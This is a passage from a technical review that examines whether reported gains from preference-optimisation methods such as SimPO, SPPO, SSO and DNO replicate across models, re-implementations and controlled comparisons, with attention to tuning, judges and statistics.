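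Many researchers have reused these set-ups, in whole or in part. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) uses all four, along with the training data that Meng and colleagues released for the instruct models. In 2026, Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested HyPO on all four, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same for another variant of DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses only the two SFT checkpoints, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026) only the two instruct models. Mistral-7B dates from September 2023 and Llama 3 from April 2024, so the October paper tests its method on models that were about two and a half years old or older.

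Papers that reuse the grid's data can also lose part of the grid's design. The October paper trains both of its models on responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated. These pairs are on-policy for Llama but not for Mistral, and the paper includes the Mistral results only for reference.

Two groups can test the same grid of models and still get different scores for the same baseline. Starting from the SFT-only Mistral, DPO scored 22.6% in Yuan, Yu and colleagues' trials but 15.1% in Meng and colleagues'. The newer DPO score is higher than SimPO's original 21.5%. But from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two groups' DPO scores were almost the same, 40.9% and 40.3%. Differences in tuning and in how the groups generated responses can therefore affect scores more than the choice between two losses.

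### Trials outside the grid

Yuan, Yu and colleagues also tested two models outside the grid, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. HyPO beat DPO by 5.3 and 10.1 points in LC win rate on these models, and by 3.8 to 10.4 points in the grid. This is unusually broad evidence of a gain, but its cause is less clear.

The researchers used a model already trained with SimPO as HyPO's frozen reference, instead of HyPO's starting checkpoint. When they removed this advantage in the two Llama trials, HyPO's scores fell from 34.7% to 29.3% and from 49.5% to 45.3%. The lower scores are still 4 to 5 points above DPO's but slightly below SimPO's 30.7% and 46.0%, so HyPO's lead over SimPO on Llama depended on the SimPO-trained reference.

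Meng and colleagues got their best result outside the grid, from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. SimPO raised the model's LC win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the trained model placed 25th on Chatbot Arena, where the original had placed 36th. This is rare evidence that human voters also preferred a model after such training. But the researchers had also replaced PairRM with a stronger annotator, ArmoRM, and the Arena result compares the trained model only with its starting checkpoint, so it supports the procedure as a whole rather than SimPO's loss in particular.

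Some recent work tests other model families but keeps to the same size. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) tests three instruct models with 7 billion parameters each, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, and uses the much newer Kimi K3 as annotator. Every method gets the same number of verdicts from the annotator, which removes one common source of unfairness.

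### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues tested their self-rewarding method on a much larger model, Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of answering prompts and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model then made 3,964 preference pairs for one round of DPO and 6,942 for the next. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

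The main attraction of this design is that the annotator can improve along with the model. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of response pairs before DPO to 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second, although the researchers added no new examples of judging. The test set had only 541 examples, so improvements of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance.

The model's responses improved more clearly. After one round of DPO, GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses on 55.5% of prompts and the original model's on 11.7%. After a second round, it preferred the second-round model's responses on 47.7% and the first-round model's on 12.5%. The model did not improve when the researchers added only good responses to the training data, without contrasting them with bad ones, which supports the use of pairs.

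On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Responses also grew longer, and the paper gives no length-controlled scores to correct for this, so the size of the real improvement is uncertain. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.78 to 7.25, with smaller gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning than in subjects such as writing.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that they tested only one setting. They did not try a smaller model, which might be too poor a judge to produce useful labels, or a model from another family.

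### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used a separate annotator, PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. They object that the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single quality score, so it cannot describe the preferences of people who prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their method, SPPO, instead uses the probability that one response beats another. It treats training as a game between two language models, won by the one whose response the annotator prefers. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a model that no opponent would beat more than half the time.

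A standard algorithm for such games makes each response more likely in proportion to how well it does against the current model:

$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,w(y)}$$

$p_t$ is the model in round $t$, $w(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a response from that model, and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. SPPO approximates this rule by minimising a squared error:

$$\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_t(y)} - \eta\left(w(y)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

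A response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of $0.3\eta$, so it should become more likely. One that wins 20% has a target of $-0.3\eta$, so it should become less likely, and one that wins half should stay as likely as before. Because each response has its own target, the chosen response is less likely to lose probability during training than with DPO.

Wu and colleagues proved that the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. This guarantee has little bearing on their experimental results, because the experiments had only three rounds and tested each round's model separately.

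In each round, the model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM compared them all with one another, and the researchers trained on the best and worst. They used the two instruct models from the SimPO grid but compared SPPO with iterative versions of DPO and IPO only on Mistral. The table gives LC win rates:

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
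|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |

After one round on Mistral, models trained with the three losses scored within about a point of each other. SPPO finished 6.2 points ahead of DPO because it kept improving and DPO did not. Its lead is 4.3 points over DPO's best round, and only 2.1 over a Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with three rounds of DPO and PairRM. Much of SPPO's apparent advantage therefore depends on which DPO run it is compared with.

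After the third and final round, PairRM ranked the IPO model above the SPPO model, even though IPO's LC win rate was 8.5 points lower. IPO's responses had grown to an average of 2,760 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO, and Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards longer responses. They had also used PairRM to choose the settings for every method, which may have favoured settings that exploited this bias.

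SPPO's gain of 15.9 points on Llama looks larger than its gain on Mistral, but it is hard to interpret without a DPO baseline. Meng and colleagues gained 14.3 points from the same checkpoint with a single round of ordinary DPO, also on pairs labelled by PairRM. The comparison is rough because the two groups measured different starting scores, but it suggests that most of SPPO's gain on Llama may not depend on its loss function.

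### S-SPPO

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gives a confident verdict on two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO takes these verdicts at face value and trains the model to separate the responses. S-SPPO corrects the win probability according to how similar the responses are:

$$w_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-S)\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

$S$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a separate text-embedding model. If PairRM gives a response a 90% chance of winning and $S$ is 0.9, the corrected probability is 54%, so the pair has little effect on training. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart.

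The S-SPPO researchers used the same two instruct models, annotator and number of rounds as Wu and colleagues. S-SPPO finished at 30.8% on Mistral and 41.0% on Llama, 2.3 and 2.2 points above the SPPO scores, which they copied from the original paper. They also downloaded the released SPPO models and scored them alongside their own with another GPT-4 judge set-up. There, S-SPPO led by 1.2 points on Mistral and 2.7 on Llama. S-SPPO led in all four comparisons, but each lead is small enough to be due to chance, and both judge set-ups scored the same trained models, so the results are not independent.

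The change of judge set-up had a larger effect than the new method. Before any training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9% under one set-up and 28.3% under the other. S-SPPO's best-known result, an LC win rate of 47.5% on Llama, comes from the higher-scoring set-up, so the gain over the checkpoint is 19.2 points, not the 24.6 points implied by the more familiar starting score of 22.9%. The paper uses the wrong starting score for Mistral when it says S-SPPO doubled the LC win rate from 14.72%, which is the raw win rate. The LC win rate started at 17.11%.

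Chen, Zhu and colleagues also list results for iterative DPO and IPO, again only on Mistral. These results match Wu and colleagues' figures to two decimal places. Neither paper compares its method with DPO on Llama.

### How Self-Steering Optimization makes its pairs

Self-Steering Optimization (SSO) was tested more fully than either of these methods. Xiang and colleagues trained two model families from both SFT and instruct checkpoints, compared SSO with the simpler method PBAA, and repeated the experiment with another loss function.

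The method begins with two contrasting principles for each prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a request to put three similes in order. The good principle is to identify what the similes have in common and explain the order, while the bad principle is to ignore the request and give a vague, generic response. The model being trained then writes three responses: $y^+$ under the good principle, $y^-$ under the bad one, and $y^o$ with no principle.

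PBAA trains directly on $y^+$ and $y^-$, although the model would rarely write anything like $y^-$ in normal use. SSO first trains its data generator, a copy of the model, to write more realistic pairs. With $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the prompt plus the good or bad principle, the generator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(x^+; y^+, y^-) + \gamma\,s(x^+; y^+) + \ell(x^-; y^o, y^+) + \gamma\,s(x^-; y^o)$$

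Here $\ell(x; a, b)$ is a preference loss such as DPO's, with $a$ as the chosen response and $b$ as the rejected one. The term $s(x; a)$ is the SFT loss, which trains the generator to imitate $a$. The value of $\gamma$ is 0.1.

The first half of the formula strengthens the response to the good principle. The second half trains the generator to respond to the bad principle with something like its ordinary response, $y^o$. The final pairs therefore contrast an unusually good response with one the model might have written. Xiang and colleagues trained the generator on 8,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The generator then wrote pairs for all 60,000 prompts, and they trained the original model on those pairs.

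If the generator instead learns to answer the bad principle with $y^-$, the final model's LC win rate falls from 35.0% to 31.8% for the Llama SFT checkpoint and from 43.0% to 38.6% for the Qwen2 one. Both drops remove more than half of SSO's lead over PBAA, as one would expect if the benefit comes from more realistic rejected responses.

### SSO from SFT and instruct checkpoints

In the main experiment, Xiang and colleagues used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the pairs:

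| Starting checkpoint | Before | UltraFeedback | PBAA | SSO | SSO's gain over checkpoint | SSO's lead over PBAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 20.6% | 22.0% | 29.5% | 35.0% | 14.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, SFT | 20.1% | 20.2% | 37.7% | 43.0% | 22.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.1% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 25.6% | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 19.5% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 17.0 | 1.8 |

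SSO had the highest LC win rate in every row, but its lead over PBAA was about three times as large starting from the SFT checkpoints as from the instruct ones. In Elo points, the leads were about 40 and 15 respectively. A lead of 1.8 percentage points is well within sampling error. The difference in lead between the two kinds of checkpoint is not firmly established either, since it is only about 1.5 times its rough standard error.

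Xiang and colleagues ran Arena-Hard only for Llama. SSO scored 1.7 points higher than PBAA when training started from the SFT checkpoint and 2.2 points higher when it started from the instruct checkpoint. Each score has a reported margin of error of about 2 points either way, so these results neither confirm SSO's lead nor show it shrinking.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the complex alignment process the instruct models had already been through. That cannot fully explain Llama's result, because Meng and colleagues' DPO run and Wu and colleagues' SPPO run each raised the same instruct model by 14 points or more. Both runs used PairRM to choose among the model's ordinary responses. This approach may work better than contrasting principles for a model that already responds well.

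One of the starting scores also looks wrong. The SSO paper gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct an LC win rate of 20.1% and a raw win rate of 13.2%, the same figures as for the Qwen2 SFT checkpoint. Other papers report higher scores for this Llama model. Wu and colleagues give 22.9% LC and 22.6% raw, Meng and colleagues give 26.0% and 25.3%, and *RainbowPO* gives an LC win rate of 22.9%. The raw win rate in the SSO paper is little more than half the other reported raw rates, so the most likely explanation is a copying error.

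If the Llama instruct model's true LC score before SSO was 22.9%, SSO improved it by 2.7 points instead of 5.5. If it was 26.0%, SSO did not improve it. SSO's leads over PBAA and UltraFeedback do not depend on this score.

### The same comparison with IPO

The comparison with UltraFeedback changes completely when Xiang and colleagues replace DPO with IPO:

| Starting checkpoint | UltraFeedback: DPO → IPO | SSO: DPO → IPO | SSO's lead with DPO | SSO's lead with IPO |
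|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 22.0% → 48.1% | 35.0% → 51.4% | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, SFT | 20.2% → 43.9% | 43.0% → 46.2% | 22.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% → 32.1% | 25.6% → 32.4% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.4% → 30.9% | 36.5% → 28.4% | 16.1 | −2.5 |

SSO's lead over the UltraFeedback baseline averages 13.4 points with DPO but less than 1 point with IPO, where the baseline scores higher in one of the four cases. On the Llama SFT checkpoint, changing the loss raised the baseline's score by 26.1 points, twice SSO's lead over it in the main experiment.

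When the loss is IPO, models trained on UltraFeedback score almost as well as those trained on SSO's pairs. This weakens Xiang and colleagues' explanation that UltraFeedback scores poorly because its responses are off-policy, since they are just as off-policy with IPO. Off-policy responses may still be a disadvantage with DPO in particular.

More likely, the DPO baseline was badly tuned. It raised the Qwen2 SFT checkpoint by only 0.1 points, whereas Meng and colleagues gained 6.7 and 12.0 points by training SFT checkpoints on UltraFeedback with DPO. Other groups have also found that DPO works better than IPO. In the SimPO grid, IPO scored 3 to 7 points below DPO from every checkpoint, and *RainbowPO* reports that DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 after each was tuned separately. Xiang and colleagues describe their search as simple and report one learning rate and one value of $\beta$. Settings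 that suited the self-made pairs may not have suited UltraFeedback.

A fairer comparison gives each set of pairs the loss that works better for it. SSO then leads UltraFeedback by 3.3, 2.3, 0.3 and 5.6 points, in the order of the table, and PBAA by 3.5, 1.4, 2.3 and 1.8. SSO leads in all eight comparisons, so its pairs may well be slightly better than the alternatives. But its large advantage over UltraFeedback in the main experiment comes mostly from the choice of loss.

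### Outside help and model size

Xiang and colleagues say that SSO needs no human annotation or external models, but their main experiments used principles written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the models they trained. To test how much this mattered, they repeated the SFT trials with principles from a 3-billion-parameter model. SSO still raised the Llama checkpoint's score by 13.4 points and the Qwen2 checkpoint's by 18.5, and they conclude that the method is robust.

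That conclusion holds for the gain over the checkpoint but not for SSO's lead over PBAA. With the small model's principles, the lead fell from 5.5 to 2.2 points on Llama and from 5.3 to 2.4 on Qwen2. On Llama, this was partly because PBAA scored slightly higher with those principles, at 31.8% instead of 29.5%. SSO's additional training stage may therefore help less without a large model to write the principles, although differences this small could also be chance.

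Most of the trained models are similar in size. SSO, SPPO and S-SPPO each have results for one or two models with 7 billion parameters and one or two with 8 billion. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested HyPO on models of up to 12 billion parameters, but the largest, Mistral-Nemo, is a later model than Mistral-7B and not a larger version of it. Self-Rewarding Language Models used a 70-billion-parameter model from a different family, with a different annotator and set of prompts. None of these trials ran the same method on a small and a large model from one family, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences.

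## Independent re-implementations

Even when researchers test their method on several models, every run depends on their code and tuning. A re-implementation by another group changes both. If the second group also finds a gain, the gain does not depend on an undocumented detail of the original code. A failure to reproduce the gain is harder to interpret, because the second group may have made a mistake or tuned the method badly.

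Scoring the models that the original group released takes less compute than retraining them, but it tests only the evaluation, not the training. *LSC-DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, did this with the checkpoints from SimPO's Llama-3-8B SFT trial, using two Arena-Hard set-ups with currently available judges. Every preference-optimised model scored below the SFT baseline on Arena-Hard, which did not happen on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench. The models had not changed, so the reversal must come from the benchmark, the judges or the way the researchers generated responses.

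### How Direct Nash Optimization works

The most detailed re-implementation is a November 2026 study of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) by Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company. They found no earlier independent re-implementation of DNO.

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, set the same goal as SPPO, a Nash equilibrium, and start from the same ideal update, with $1/\beta$ controlling its size. DNO approximates this update by comparing two numbers for each pair of responses:

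$$z = \sigma\big(w(y_1) - w(y_2)\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_1 - d_2)\big)$$

Here $w(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats one from the current model, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the log-ratios from the DPO loss, with the model at the start of the round as the reference. Training minimises $-z\log\hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$, which is lowest when $\hat z$ equals $z$. If $z$ is 1, this is the DPO loss. If the responses win 80% and 20% of their comparisons, $z$ is only $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 0.65, so the loss is lowest when their log-ratios differ modestly.

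The theoretical guarantee starts from the fact that the ideal update maximises

$$P(p \text{ beats } p_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the current model and $p$ the new one. A model that doesn't change beats itself half the time and has a KL of zero, so it scores 0.5. The best new model must score at least as much. It therefore beats the old model with a probability of at least 0.5 plus $\beta$ times the KL, and every exact round is an improvement unless the model has stopped changing.

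Rosset and colleagues also bound the error from training on a finite number of pairs. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of pairs, provided the pairs cover the kinds of responses the new model will write. Drawing on earlier work, they show that an equal mixture of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. These guarantees do not imply that benchmark scores will rise, because they concern the annotator's preferences on the training prompts.

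### The practical version

Calculating $w(y)$ exactly would mean comparing a response with everything the model might write. Both groups therefore tested a practical version that uses an annotator's scores instead. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o first wrote one response to every UltraFeedback prompt. Each of three rounds then used a different third of the prompts:

1. The model being trained writes five responses to each prompt.
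2. GPT-4o scores these five and its own response together, from 0 to 6.
3. Any response that scores at least 5 becomes the chosen one in a pair with each response that scores at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough when the model's response beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to overrate its own writing.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, along with a sample of pairs from earlier rounds.

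For example, if the model's responses score 6, 5, 3, 3 and 2 and GPT-4o's response scores 5, the prompt produces ten pairs. Nine match a response scoring 5 or 6 with one scoring 2 or 3, and the tenth matches the model's 6, as the preferred response, with GPT-4o's 5.

The guarantee does not apply to this version. The DPO loss treats $z$ as 1, but two win probabilities can differ by at most 1, so $z$ cannot exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues propose multiplying both $w$ and $\beta$ by a constant, which brings $z$ closer to 1 without changing the ideal update. A large constant weakens their error bound, so they keep only pairs with a large gap in score, but nobody has established how a two-point gap on the scoring scale relates to a difference in win probability. The practical version is in effect iterative DPO with a particular rule for choosing pairs, and it returns a single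 model instead of the mixture that the convergence result describes.

### Results on two other models

Rosset and colleagues tested DNO from one starting checkpoint, a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Three rounds of DNO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 22.6%, compared with 19.5% for DPO on a fixed dataset. With six rounds and about ten times as many prompts, the win rate reached 33%.

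The paper makes the improvement look larger than it was. The abstract reports a gain of 26 points, calculated by subtracting a raw starting score of 7% from the final length-controlled (LC) score, but the gain in LC score was 22.3 points. Training also began from a checkpoint that had completed only one pass of supervised fine-tuning, and two more passes alone raised the LC win rate to 15.9%. Measured from that score, the three-round gain is 6.7 points instead of 11.8.

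Tsai and colleagues started from two released instruct models. These LC win rates are against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| SFT, 3 epochs | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| DNO, round 3, open-weight annotator | 40.1% | 16.3% |

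Both models improved in every round with GPT-4o as annotator. Mistral gained fewer percentage points than Llama but almost twice as many Elo points (about 197 versus 101). The published description was therefore enough for another group to get a large gain on this benchmark from different starting checkpoints.

Replacing GPT-4o as annotator with Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large 2 kept 62% of Llama's gain and 82% of Mistral's. The researchers did not record which model supplied the extra response in these runs, so the result shows only that the scoring step can use an open-weight model.

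After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama also scored 41.4%, above the 70-billion-parameter version. This is weak evidence for DNO in particular, because SimPO had already raised a small Llama 3 model above the 70-billion-parameter one on AlpacaEval 2.

The paper is recent, but all its runs date from the second half of 2024. Tsai and colleagues note that GPT-4o is no longer a leading judge and that newer models have replaced this Mistral model.

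A bigger problem is that GPT-4o scored the training responses, wrote the extra response to each prompt, judged the final comparisons and was one of the two opponents. Its own response was the chosen one in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs. Other experiments have found preference leakage, so part of the gain may come from responses that resemble GPT-4o's. Using the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the second opponent does not remove this problem, because GPT-4o was still the judge.

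Response length is another reason for caution. Mistral's average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, even though the scoring instructions reward conciseness. The growth was similar with Mistral Large 2 as annotator, so it was not specific to GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues have not checked whether the length correction works for responses this long.

### How much the score depends on the pipeline

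Three of Tsai and colleagues' Llama runs used the full DNO method with the same two-point margin. The main run scored 45.3%. A run in the configuration they used for ablations (experiments that remove or change one component) scored 43.9%. A run with separate scripts and a limit of 2,000 training steps per round scored 37.7%. Their one DPO baseline scored 37.0%, so DNO's lead is 8.3, 6.9 or 0.7 points, depending on the run. They ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much of this spread comes from the scripts, the step limit or chance.

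The ablations have a similar problem. All these runs used Llama, with GPT-4o as annotator, judge and opponent:

| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, five responses per prompt | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Full method, three responses per prompt | 46.0% | 41.4% | 2,700 |
| Without GPT-4o's responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
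| Only pairs that prefer GPT-4o's response | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The four restricted versions scored 5.9 to 8.9 points below the full method in LC win rate, but three of them were within a point of it in raw win rate. The run with three responses per prompt and the run without GPT-4o's responses differ by 9.0 points in LC win rate, but by only 0.5 points in raw win rate and 2% in average length. This is possible because the length regression uses the length of each response and not just the average, but it means that the apparent value of GPT-4o's responses depends almost entirely on that regression.

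The evidence for reusing earlier pairs is stronger. The run without them started from an SFT checkpoint, and a matching run that reused them scored higher on both measures, at 44.9% LC and 45.1% raw. The results for pair selection agree with those of an earlier study by Rosset and colleagues, who found that always choosing the stronger model's response did worst, keeping only pairs in which the annotator preferred that response did better, and the full rule did best.

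Other settings had little effect. Varying the number of responses per prompt from one to seven changed the LC win rate by at most 2.1 points. Raising the minimum score gap from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the score rose from 36.6% to 38.1%. These comparisons also changed the mix of pairs and the amount of training, so they do not isolate the effect of either setting.

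Repeating the main run would have helped separate real effects from chance. One run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours, with generation and training on four A100 GPUs. Two more seeds could have reused GPT-4o's responses, so each would have needed about 64,000 scoring calls. Some smaller studies repeat their runs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of models that learn to exploit their own judge, uses three seeds for its main results and repeats the training loop with a Gemma model in place of Qwen3.

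### Rival methods as baselines

Most re-implementations appear as baselines in papers that propose a different method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than its rivals. Two rival methods left Tsai and colleagues' Llama model below its starting score. The model finished at 31.3% with SPPO and 29.9% with online DPO, which makes and labels a new pair for each prompt during training. In contrast, Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 15.9 points for SPPO on Llama 3.

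Tsai and colleagues were right to draw no conclusion about either method, because they tried only two learning rates, and these produced win rates 5 to 10 points apart. Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods appear better. If each method's scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of two settings would be about 2.3 points above the average and the best of 15 about 6.9 points above it. The method tuned over 15 settings would appear to lead by about 4.7 points, more than SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

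Some papers make fairer comparisons by tuning the competing methods more thoroughly. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 combinations of settings for SimPO, then tested four learning rates with the best two from each group. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned SimPO over two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four pairs of loss settings. SimPO improved an 8-billion-parameter SFT model by an average of 5.2 points over 11 benchmarks, about 1 point less than DPO did. After so wide a search, poor tuning is unlikely to explain SimPO's smaller gain. But most of these benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or coding, so the result does not contradict SimPO's lead on chat benchmarks.

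A baseline can also work differently from the method it is named after. SPIN originally used the responses in an SFT dataset as the chosen responses. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's responses instead, and their version raised the average on six standard benchmarks by 0.8 points, compared with 5.0 in the original SPIN paper. Their version's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 63.5% to 44.8%, while the other five scores rose. The gap between the two studies could come from the different responses, the stronger starting checkpoint or some other part of the set-up.

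The wording of a comparison can also exaggerate the weakness of a competing method. Chen, Zhu and colleagues write that S-SPPO prevents the "rapid collapse" often seen with SPPO. Their evidence includes a fall in SPPO's MT-Bench score on Llama-3 from 8.01 to 7.93, which is far too small to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of 80 questions.

Despite these problems, Rosset and colleagues, Tsai and colleagues and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* all report that training on new preference pairs over repeated rounds beats DPO on a fixed dataset. Each used a different set-up, so their agreement is more persuasive than the margin any one of them reports.

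### Self-rewarding on smaller models

Yuan and colleagues reported their self-rewarding results only for a 70-billion-parameter model, and two groups with rival methods have since tried the approach on much smaller ones. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wrote their own version because the original code and data were not public. They used the original scoring prompt and trained two Mistral models for three rounds:

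| Stage | Mistral-7B SFT, LC | Mistral-7B-Instruct, LC | Mistral-7B-Instruct, raw | Instruct model's average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.7% | 23.5% | 16.1% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 12.6% | 26.7% | 26.1% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 11.4% | 24.8% | 27.2% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 10.7% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 2,871 |

On the instruct model, the raw win rate rose by 12.3 points, similar to the gain Yuan and colleagues reported between their first and third models. The LC win rate rose by only 0.5 points overall because it fell after the first round. Whether the original result replicated therefore depends on the measure, and Yuan and colleagues reported no LC scores to compare.

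Poor labels are a likely cause. When the models gave different scores to the two responses in a RewardBench pair, the SFT model picked the better one about half the time, no better than guessing, and the instruct model did so about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' own method trains a model to judge responses in agreement with the preferences implied by its DPO log-ratios. It raised the two LC win rates by 14.1 and 13.0 points.

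The comparison was not entirely equal, because the researchers describe a penalty on long responses only for their own method. But removing that penalty from the final round lowered the SFT model's score by only 1.5 points, so it probably does not explain most of the difference. A more serious concern is that the same SFT model gained only 5.7 points when a strong external reward model labelled the pairs, so the baseline training may have been weak for reasons other than the labels.

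Wang, He and colleagues (2024) test the labels more clearly in *CREAM*. They trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters for two rounds and measured average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, science and mathematics. Llama-3 barely changed, from 80.2% to 80.7%, while Llama-2 fell from 49.4% to 40.1%. When an external reward model, helped by the correct answers, labelled the pairs instead, Llama-2 rose to 59.4%. The training loop could therefore improve Llama-2 when the labels were good.

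Wang and colleagues' main baseline ranked responses by the model's log-ratios, whereas the original method had the model score them with a prompt. They made this change because small models judge poorly, and a version with prompt-based scoring got worse from the first round. Yuan and colleagues had not claimed their method would work at this size. Neither rival group trained a 70-billion-parameter model, so these failures limit how widely self-rewarding applies but do not refute the original result.

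## Controlled comparisons of training algorithms

In a controlled comparison, researchers train a model with each method using the same codebase, data and starting checkpoint, so that only the algorithm differs.

### The OXRL study

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) introduces OXRL, a framework in which 51 training algorithms share the same code for loading models, ordering data and scoring results. Li used it for about 240 runs on the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models generated their own preference pairs from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, so the study tests automated preference optimisation directly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the dataset's reference solutions instead.

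Two of the algorithms are new here. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. SGRPO is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model answers each problem four times and training favours answers that do better than the group's average. The table gives the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
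|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO ranked last among these methods at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7B. Li concludes that rankings from small models do not predict rankings at 7B, and recommends SimPO for models of 7B or larger.

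### Correcting for 19 comparisons

Li also trained DPO and 19 variants of it at 1.5B parameters, with five seeds each. If no variant truly differed from DPO and the 19 comparisons with it were independent, there would still be a 62% chance ($1 - 0.95^{19}$) of at least one false positive at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a variant counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less, even if the tests are not independent.

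No variant beat DPO by this standard. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the best variant, ORPO, which combines SFT and a preference term in one loss, averaged 53.9%. The p-value for ORPO was 0.013, which would have been significant in a single test but was not significant after correction. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

The correction makes real differences easier to miss, especially with few seeds. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs. A variant with the same spread would need to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which is hard to believe given that ORPO's 4.1-point lead did not pass.

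Some smaller differences may well be real. In separate runs at 1.5B with three seeds per method, every IPO run beat every DPO run, by 3.2 points on average. The study is therefore good evidence that none of these variants is dramatically better than DPO on GSM8K at these settings, but much weaker evidence for Li's estimate that the loss function accounts for only about 1 point.

### The seeding bug

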